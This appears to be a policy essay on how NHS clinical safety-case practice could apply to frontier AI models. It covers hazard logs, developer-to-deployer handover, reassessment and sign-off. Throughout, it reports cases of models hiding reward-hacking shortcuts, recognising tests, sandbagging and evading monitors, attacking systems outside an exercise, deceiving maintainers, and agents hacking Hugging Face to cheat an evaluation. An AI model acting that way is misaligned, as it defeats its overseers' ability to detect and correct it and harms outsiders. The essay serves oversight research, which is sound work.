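| Actions and notes | Repeat the run with the setting corrected and measure the silent share; search earlier runs for the same mistake; plant known shortcuts and count how many each control catches |
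| Owner of the residual risk | Head of model training |
| Status | Open; no release of any affected model |

The entry gives a measured rate instead of an NHS score because the run measured how often the model hid a shortcut, not how often anyone came to harm. The potential impact is plausible. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) recounts that in July hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to learn how to cheat on an evaluation without getting caught.

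This hazard was also what the NHS standards call "known and foreseeable". In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) had described an OpenAI paper showing that models under enough training pressure learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning. He concluded that developers should never train a model against the method they use to catch it misbehaving. Google has a similar rule and broke it by accident. A wrong setting also switched off Anthropic's biological filters on some platforms. Verification therefore has to establish where a control is operating as well as whether it works there.

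Some developers deliberately penalise bad behaviour. At xAI, a language model judges how severe the behaviour is, and xAI then reduces the reward (*Grok 4.20 model card*, 2026). This may work well, but the NHS rule would also require xAI to test whether the behaviour had stopped or had only become harder for the judge to detect.

Google's mistake also shows that one control can weaken another. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes an earlier plan to rest the case on three largely independent arguments, including that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage and that it did not intend any. The team came to think the plan was not workable at present. If a training penalty can stop a monitor from detecting misbehaviour, the developer should test the two together. Goodfire's detector might help, because it looks for a signal inside the model that accompanies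 cheating, but it would need its own entry and tests.

NHS evidence for verification comes mostly from cases where nobody did it, such as the QRISK2 errors.

The most serious difficulty for AI developers is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but if the effect is real, developers will also have to sample ordinary use. They will also have to inspect the model's work as well as its explanations. peralice at first took some flagged solutions for grading errors because the model's explanations sounded honest, then found that the numbers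 it reported differed from those in its code.

### Separate safety cases for the developer and the deployer

An NHS hospital has the manufacturer's safety case when it writes its own. NHS England says that manufacturers should also give their documents to organisations that are still considering a product, if they ask. A company that builds on a frontier model has to rely on the developer's public documents, which were not written for the company's product.

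This arrangement could suit a language model even though it has no single setting, because the NHS already assesses something similar. The NHS publishes record standards, which set out what information a referral letter or a care record should contain, and software companies build them into their products. The *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report* acknowledges that DCB0129 cannot apply in full, because a professional standard is not a manufactured IT system, but the project team still followed DCB0129's guidance on assessing hazards. The NHS safety case for another record standard flags some implementation risks, and vendors and sites are expected to find further mitigations when they write their own cases.

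A model developer, a scribe manufacturer and a hospital could divide the work the same way. The developer's handover document to the manufacturer might include these rows.

| Hazard | What the developer reports | Control the scribe manufacturer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| The note adds or omits a clinical fact | Error rates when the model summarises conversations | Tests on its own consultations; evidence that doctors catch errors in drafts |
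| An update changes the notes | Dated versions and 60 days' notice before withdrawing one | Repeat tests before switching versions |
| A doctor asks the scribe for a diagnosis | How often the model gives one | Limits on what users can ask, and monitoring of attempts |
| The model misreports its own work | How often it takes shortcuts without mentioning them | Checks that do not rely on the model's account |

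The manufacturer would then write its own handover to the hospital, which would have to give doctors time to read the drafts.

Someone on the receiving side has to accept these duties. For its core information standard, the NHS planned for the safety officer to hand the safety case to a named clinical director, after which NHS Digital would own the case and its residual risks. The Royal College of Physicians' *Record standards safety case* says that the remaining risk has passed to implementers along with guidance. Implementers can ignore this guidance until it becomes a requirement, and the document says it is important that it does.

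Oskrochi and colleagues found that about three-quarters of hospital deployments had no manufacturer's safety case on record, so the handover usually fails at the first step. One trust said it had asked some suppliers for the documents, had not received them, and had put the systems into use anyway. An AI developer could avoid this by making the handover a condition of commercial access for high-risk uses, with the customer confirming in writing which controls it will operate.

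A powerful developer might use the document to push its risks onto small customers. It can easily write that the customer must check every output, so it should have to show that a typical customer can operate each control.

### Reassessment after incidents and changes

Manufacturers of NHS software must revisit their safety cases after incidents and modifications. In its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) found a sensible way to do this when new models come out often. It stated the conditions under which the same analysis would cover a later model, and found that Claude Opus 4.1 met them. But Anthropic left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's use after release so that the argument would carry over more easily, even though an NHS safety officer would want that evidence most.

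A frontier developer could list in advance the events that reopen a hazard log entry, such as new training, a changed safeguard, access to a new tool or an incident in which a control failed. The list should include incidents at other companies. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, every developer of AI agents had reason to review its entries on cheating.

Hospitals and manufacturers often neglect this duty, and incident reports can come late or never. In one case that Oskrochi and colleagues cite, a Cerner record system sent clinical orders to the wrong locations. Nobody discovered the fault or acted on it for two years, and reviewers linked it to 149 events that harmed patients. A developer should therefore also schedule checks, such as sending a harmless test request to its biological filters on every platform each week.

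The amount of review can depend on the change. A corrected filter might need one test and a line in the log at first, with a fuller review afterwards, while a newly trained model would need a review of the whole safety case. Scaling the review this way can allow for the objections developers will raise, that they change their models and safeguards too often to reassess everything and that a heavy process would delay urgent fixes.

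### Separate signatures for the analysis and the risk

In a hospital, the NHS standards separate approving the analysis from accepting the risk. OpenAI's arrangement comes closest to this, but a recommendation to release a model combines the two judgements. METR separated them when it agreed with a conclusion in Anthropic's February report but found the report's evidence for it inadequate.

At a frontier developer, a safety officer would sign the report to confirm that the team had looked for hazards properly and that the evidence supported its risk ratings. The officer could sign even if the report rated the risk as high. The chief executive would then sign a separate statement naming and accepting the main residual risks. If the officer refused to sign, the company could not release the model until someone had corrected the analysis.

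NHS managers have tended to treat the officer's approval as settling both questions. Requiring the chief executive to list the risks in their own statement would make this harder, though a busy executive could still sign whatever staff had drafted.

An employee's independence is also doubtful. Oskrochi and colleagues compare Clinical Safety Officers to data protection officers, who have to resist pressure from the organisation they work for. Data protection law forbids employers from dismissing or penalising data protection officers for doing their job, and AI safety officers could have the same protection. They would still have no professional register that could strike them off. Oskrochi and colleagues also want more experienced officers for more complex products. By that standard, a frontier model would need an officer with far more training than NHS officers typically get.

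### What a mandate would need

A law requiring all six practices could achieve very little. After more than 15 years of NHS standards, most of the deployments that organisations fully reported still had no safety case. Frontier developers would probably have a similar record if a law required the same documents but didn't provide for a register, inspection and paid time for the work.

The register would list every model in use, including those used only inside the company. For each model, it would record the versions, the platforms the model runs on and the state of its safety case. Some NHS trusts lack such a list, and a rich company can have the same problem, as Anthropic did when it overlooked contractor platforms.

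Inspectors would need to test the controls as well as check that the documents exist. An inspector might pick the hazard log's entry on silent shortcuts, ask for the training settings, and watch an engineer plant a shortcut to test whether the monitor detects it. The developer would have to pay for enough safety staff to keep the log up to date, and this work should not be an extra duty for people building the model.

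Frontier developers can meet these conditions more easily than hospitals can. By GovAI's count, only about a dozen companies have frameworks for catastrophic risk, whereas the NHS has hundreds of organisations with thousands of deployments between them. A small team of inspectors could read every frontier safety case in full. The developers can also afford the staff, so a missing document would be harder to excuse. But developers are racing each other to release products, which hospitals are not, and a flaw in one model can reach all of its users at once.

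The companies that build on frontier models are numerous and often small, so requiring all of them to write safety cases would recreate the NHS's difficulties on a larger scale. A shop that uses a model to answer questions about deliveries, for example, does not need a safety officer. The requirement could start with uses where an error can injure someone, such as clinical notes or the control of a power station, and expand only as fast as inspectors could keep up.

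## NHS practices that would break on general-purpose models

More staff and inspectors would help developers follow the NHS standards, but some parts would not fit frontier models. A hazard analysis for a prescribing system starts from a known use, a known group of patients and software that behaves the same way in a test as on a ward. A frontier model has no fixed use or group of people it might harm, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test.

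### Uses that nobody defined

DCB0129 requires a manufacturer to define what its system is for. The developer of a general-purpose model could only write something like "answers questions and carries out tasks on a computer", which excludes almost nothing. New uses also appear after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gained an appendix less than four weeks after the model's release, covering "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. A hazard analysis written for a model that waits for instructions would need new entries for these agents.

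Aviation regulators avoid this problem by refusing to certify software on its own. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US regulator certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. By that reasoning, nobody could certify a frontier model as safe, only a product built on it, such as an ambient scribe. The BIG argument of Habli and colleagues similarly divides the work between developer and product maker. This could work well for managing the risk of accidents in known products, but it does less for people who use the developer's chatbot directly, because no separate product maker has analysed how they use it.

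DCB0129 also does little about deliberate misuse. It requires manufacturers to identify hazards in normal and fault conditions. If a criminal gets working malicious code from a model, neither condition clearly applies, because the model has not malfunctioned but the developer did not intend that use. Safety engineers also have trouble classifying misuse as a safety or security problem. Bloomfield and Rushby define safety as the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security as the harm its surroundings may do to the system. Misuse doesn't fit neatly into either definition, because an outsider directs the system and the system harms somebody else.

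Hospitals also face deliberate attacks, though their version of the problem is milder. NHS England reported that its focus groups thought the standards dealt poorly with cybersecurity, and it asked whether safety cases should cover events such as a cyberattack that disables a system for three months. The attacker in that example breaks into the hospital's system, whereas someone who uses a frontier model to cause harm may be a paying customer, and the victim could be anyone.

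Developers have responded by restricting what some users can do. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Anthropic set the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5.1 with a wide margin and acknowledges in the model's *System Card* (2026) that they block some harmless requests. In effect, developers are replacing a definition of intended use with a list of forbidden uses. That list can include only misuses that someone has anticipated, and a question about a software flaw may look the same whether a defender or an attacker asks it.

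### Abilities that appear after the analysis

Nurses and pharmacists can foresee a tenfold insulin overdose because they have seen or heard of one. Developers often learn what a new model can do only by testing it, and a hazard analysis based on the previous model may already be out of date.

Anthropic found in its own training that a check done with an older model may not hold for a newer one. It trains models to use a computer by rewarding them for completing practice tasks. Before adding tasks, it checks whether a model could cheat on them, but it had checked some with older, weaker models that could not find certain shortcuts. Some tasks opened on a login screen and gave no password. While training Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that these tasks rewarded the model for guessing common passwords.

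When Anthropic then tested the behaviour separately, every production Claude model tried to get past the login screen in every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 tried more serious ways of breaking out of the task in about 20% of attempts. An audit found that around half of the computer-use tasks either encouraged cheating or made it possible. Anthropic removed those tasks from future training until it could fix them.

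NHS hazard lists may be incomplete too, but a prescribing system does not usually gain abilities that its supplier did not build. Anthropic's remedy is to give the weaker models that check its tasks more computing power and better instructions, so that they find more of the shortcuts a stronger model would. OpenAI now requires a new model to pass alignment tests before staff use it, then limits access for a period before releasing it more widely inside the company. These measures should expose new hazards sooner, while fewer people depend on the model.

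Anthropic lists seven blind spots in its main audit of model behaviour, including very long tasks, groups of agents working together and conversations in languages other than English. A similar list would improve an NHS hazard log, because the twelve-column log described earlier has nowhere to record hazards a team knows it has not looked for.

### Ten deaths and a million deaths

The top severity class in the NHS matrix is the death of more than one patient, so the matrix gives the same score to hazards of very different sizes, as the first two columns below show. The death counts and probabilities are invented.

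| | Faulty triage software | Engineered epidemic | Insulin overdose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths if it happens | 10 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Chance in a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 80% |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.001 | 100 | 0.8 |
| NHS severity | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Major |
| NHS likelihood | Very low | Very low | High |
| NHS score | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The epidemic's expected loss is 100,000 times that of the triage fault, but both hazards score 3. The overdose scores 4, so the organisation must reduce that risk, but it may accept the epidemic risk if further reduction is impractical. A developer who made the epidemic 1,000 times less likely would save an average of 99.9 lives a year, but the score would stay at 3, which is already the lowest for a Catastrophic hazard.

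This severity scale is adequate for most hospitals because a single software error on a ward is unlikely to kill thousands of people. It works less well for software used across the country, because an error that kills two patients on one ward gets the same severity rating as an error that kills patients at 2,600 practices.

Adding severity classes is easy. Each new class could cover ten times as many deaths as the one before, with a likelihood limit ten times stricter. If the yearly limit for 1,000 deaths were one in ten million, as in Buhl and colleagues' imaginary safety case, the limit for a million deaths would be one in ten billion.

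Nobody could show that a model met such a limit. Four years without a catastrophe from widely used AI models would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an annual chance as high as 53%. Supporting a figure of one in 10,000 from experience alone would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, and the models would have to stay the same. A developer therefore has to multiply estimates, such as the chance that someone attempts an attack, that the model gives real help and that the attack succeeds. If each of three estimates is too low by a factor of ten, the result is too low by a factor of 1,000.

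Bloomfield and Rushby describe a requirement that no single fault in a civil aircraft may cause a catastrophic failure, which avoids some of this guesswork. An inspector could apply the same rule to a frontier model by switching off one safeguard at a time and checking whether the others still stop a dangerous request. Anthropic's platforms for contractors would probably have failed this test, because one wrong setting disabled both the biological filters and the logging. The test seems more useful than a likelihood score for unprecedented harms, but it does not help if all the safeguards share a weakness.

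### Models that recognise a test

Prescribing software blocks an order for 60 units whether or not anyone is testing it, but a frontier model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

Developers already had this problem in 2025. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often recognised the scenarios as tests, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). Fortune's *'I think you're testing me'* (2025) reported that Apollo Research could not rule out that test awareness partly explained Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception.

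The 2026 figures come from two kinds of measurement. Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or examine its internal activity for signs that it suspects a test without mentioning it. According to hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview. The other figures come from OpenAI's system card and cover only written reasoning.

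| Model and setting | Share showing awareness of a test |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, main behaviour tests (internal activity) | About 29% |
| GPT-5.5, Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, replayed coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, replayed coding tasks | 9.6% |

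Good results are hard to interpret when a model often recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI reported in its release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a new test, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. Apollo, which had three days for its own tests, also saw little misbehaviour from Astra. But it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because Astra so often recognised a test.

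The UK's AI Security Institute got a worse result when it gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked systems outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it may have attacked only because it thought nobody could be hurt. But the Institute notes that other developers' models have wrongly described real environments as simulated before acting outside their instructions. Test awareness can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

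One remedy is to make the test resemble ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had already given to models and had Astra and Sol each continue them from the same point. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. After OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is better evidence than an invented scenario would provide, although removing those tasks would not catch suspicions the models did not write down.

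Anthropic looks for those suspicions with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English. In one simulated conversation, Mythos 5.1 supported an emotionally dependent user over many months and behaved well. It never mentioned a grader, but according to the tool's translation, it was internally treating the exchange as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". Most of the conversations Anthropic examined this way came from an early version of the model, and the translations may be wrong.

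Monitoring a model in real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but the monitor still has to recognise misbehaviour. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught.

Hospital inspectors face a similar problem, since a nurse may check an insulin dose more carefully when an inspector is watching. Inspectors can instead look at records from ordinary days, much as OpenAI did with its replayed tasks.

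### Approval without a profession

Unlike a Clinical Safety Officer, the person who approves a frontier model has no professional registration to lose, because no registered profession covers that work.

Setting up a register would not be enough. A panel judging a doctor can compare the doctor's conduct with what other competent doctors do, but there is much less agreement on how a careful person would decide whether to approve a frontier model. A panel could therefore punish someone for lying about test results, but would struggle to say when an honest approval was negligent. The profession would also be very small, with about a dozen possible employers, whereas a doctor who refuses to approve one hospital's safety case can look for work at hundreds of others.

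Registration is an imperfect safeguard in health care too. The UK government has said that the regulation of healthcare professionals is out of date and that this makes it hard to protect the public quickly.

Engineers of critical systems rely more on keeping checkers separate from builders. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that how much technical and organisational independence is required depends on how much harm a failure could do. At an AI company, a colleague from another team might check a small correction to a filter, while an outside organisation would check a new frontier model and have the power to reject it. Legislators could also make it an offence to sign a safety report knowing it is false, which would deter some of the same dishonesty as professional registration without needing a profession.

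### Risks to people who never chose the product

When a hospital accepts the remaining risk of an insulin overdose from its prescribing system, the risk falls on its own patients, who also benefit from the system. The NHS standards can therefore let an organisation weigh clinical benefits against a risk it cannot reduce further.

A developer's customers and shareholders get much of the benefit of a frontier model, but people with no connection to the company may bear the risk. In the AI Security Institute's exercises, Astra submitted malicious code to simulated open-source projects and invented identities to deceive their maintainers. The maintainers of a real project might never have bought anything from OpenAI or agreed to take part in a test. The same was true of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents actually hacked. A chief executive can decide to run such a test, but has no authority to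 accept the risk on behalf of outsiders.

Other harms have no single victim. Bloomfield and Rushby mention unemployment caused by systems that are just good enough, and distrust of institutions as mediocre information spreads. Neither harm requires a malicious user, and it is hard to see who could own either one in a hazard log.

Consent is also limited in hospitals, where patients rarely choose the prescribing software and may not know its name. But they have a relationship with the hospital, which has a duty to care for them.

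Habli and colleagues would include an ethics argument in the safety case, setting out how the people affected, or representatives such as regulators, come to accept the trade-offs. Nuclear regulation already works partly in this way, because an accident would harm the plant's neighbours and the operator needs a licence to run it. For a frontier model, the chief executive could accept risks to the company, and a public body would decide about risks to everybody else. But a national regulator answers to only one country, even though a cyberattack or an epidemic can harm people in others.

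### Release pace and shared faults

Under DCB0129, a manufacturer must issue a new safety case report when a modification alters the clinical risk. A new frontier model would almost always meet that test.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April. The company published cards for Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The gaps were 63, 45 and 39 days, an average of 49, and Anthropic had other releases that year. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 The System Card* remarks that documents of more than 200 pages have become frequent. According to *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, OpenAI already had a successor to Astra within days of Astra's release.

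Writing the developer's report may be easier than assessing every model change in a hospital. If a hospital used ten products built on such models, and each moved to a new model every 49 days, it would have about 74 changes a year to assess. A safety officer who completed one assessment a fortnight would manage 26. The developer's figures may also change while people are using them. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the original run.

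The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers one way to reduce this work in *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024). A manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they could have. The regulator reviews this plan once, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission for each. FDA (2024) sets out a similar plan for devices that use AI.

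This would suit a scribe whose manufacturer regularly updates its list of drug names, but it would suit a new frontier model much less well, because the developer cannot describe in advance every ability the model will gain. Developers can instead argue by comparison with an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argued that the new model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had rated very low, and showed no new concerning alignment properties. A month later, Anthropic raised its general rating for that risk from "very low" to "low". Arguing by comparison saves much work, but any error in the earlier model's assessment carries over to every model compared with that model.

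A shared model also means that hospitals can all fail at the same time. Suppose 200 hospitals use different scribes, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year. On average, two hospitals have a fault each year, and their neighbours can help. If all 200 rely on one model with the same 1% chance, the average is still two a year, but when the model has a fault, all 200 hospitals fail together. Each hospital would record the same likelihood in both cases, because its hazard log covers only its own patients.

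The QRISK2 errors showed that a shared fault can spread through the NHS even when no AI is involved. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the CrowdStrike crash of 2024, when one security company's faulty update disabled computers around the world. A model can also become unavailable without a technical fault. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, access to both models stopped on 12 June 2026, three days after the date on their system card, following a US government export-control directive.

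Releasing an update to a few customers first would limit the damage from faults that show up quickly. A hospital could also keep a second scribe that runs on a different model, preferably from another developer, because an older model from the same company may share the flaw, as Anthropic's login test showed. NHS England asked in its consultation whether the standards should cover risks that transfer across systems. Covering them would give somebody a reason to combine what each hospital sees separately.

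### Which differences are only of degree

A defender of the NHS approach could argue that hospitals already manage when all these assumptions are only partly met, and that frontier models just need the same work on a larger scale. This is largely right for release pace and shared faults, because automated tests, staged releases and central monitoring would help with both, and the NHS needs them for ordinary software anyway. It is also right for the severity scale, which can be given more classes.

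The reply may partly work for test awareness. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour. If the effects stay modest, testers can allow a margin for them, as engineers do for an imprecise instrument. A margin would not be enough if a model behaved well in tests to hide something, because the results would not show how large the margin had to be.

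AI developers, unlike hospitals, put strangers at risk, but so do nuclear plants, so the remedy already exists outside the NHS. Misuse is a more basic difference. A hospital can consider how an attacker might damage its prescribing system, but the NHS process doesn't cover what an attacker could use the system to do. More experience would not settle how likely an unprecedented catastrophe is, because the years without one have to be counted again from zero with each more capable model.
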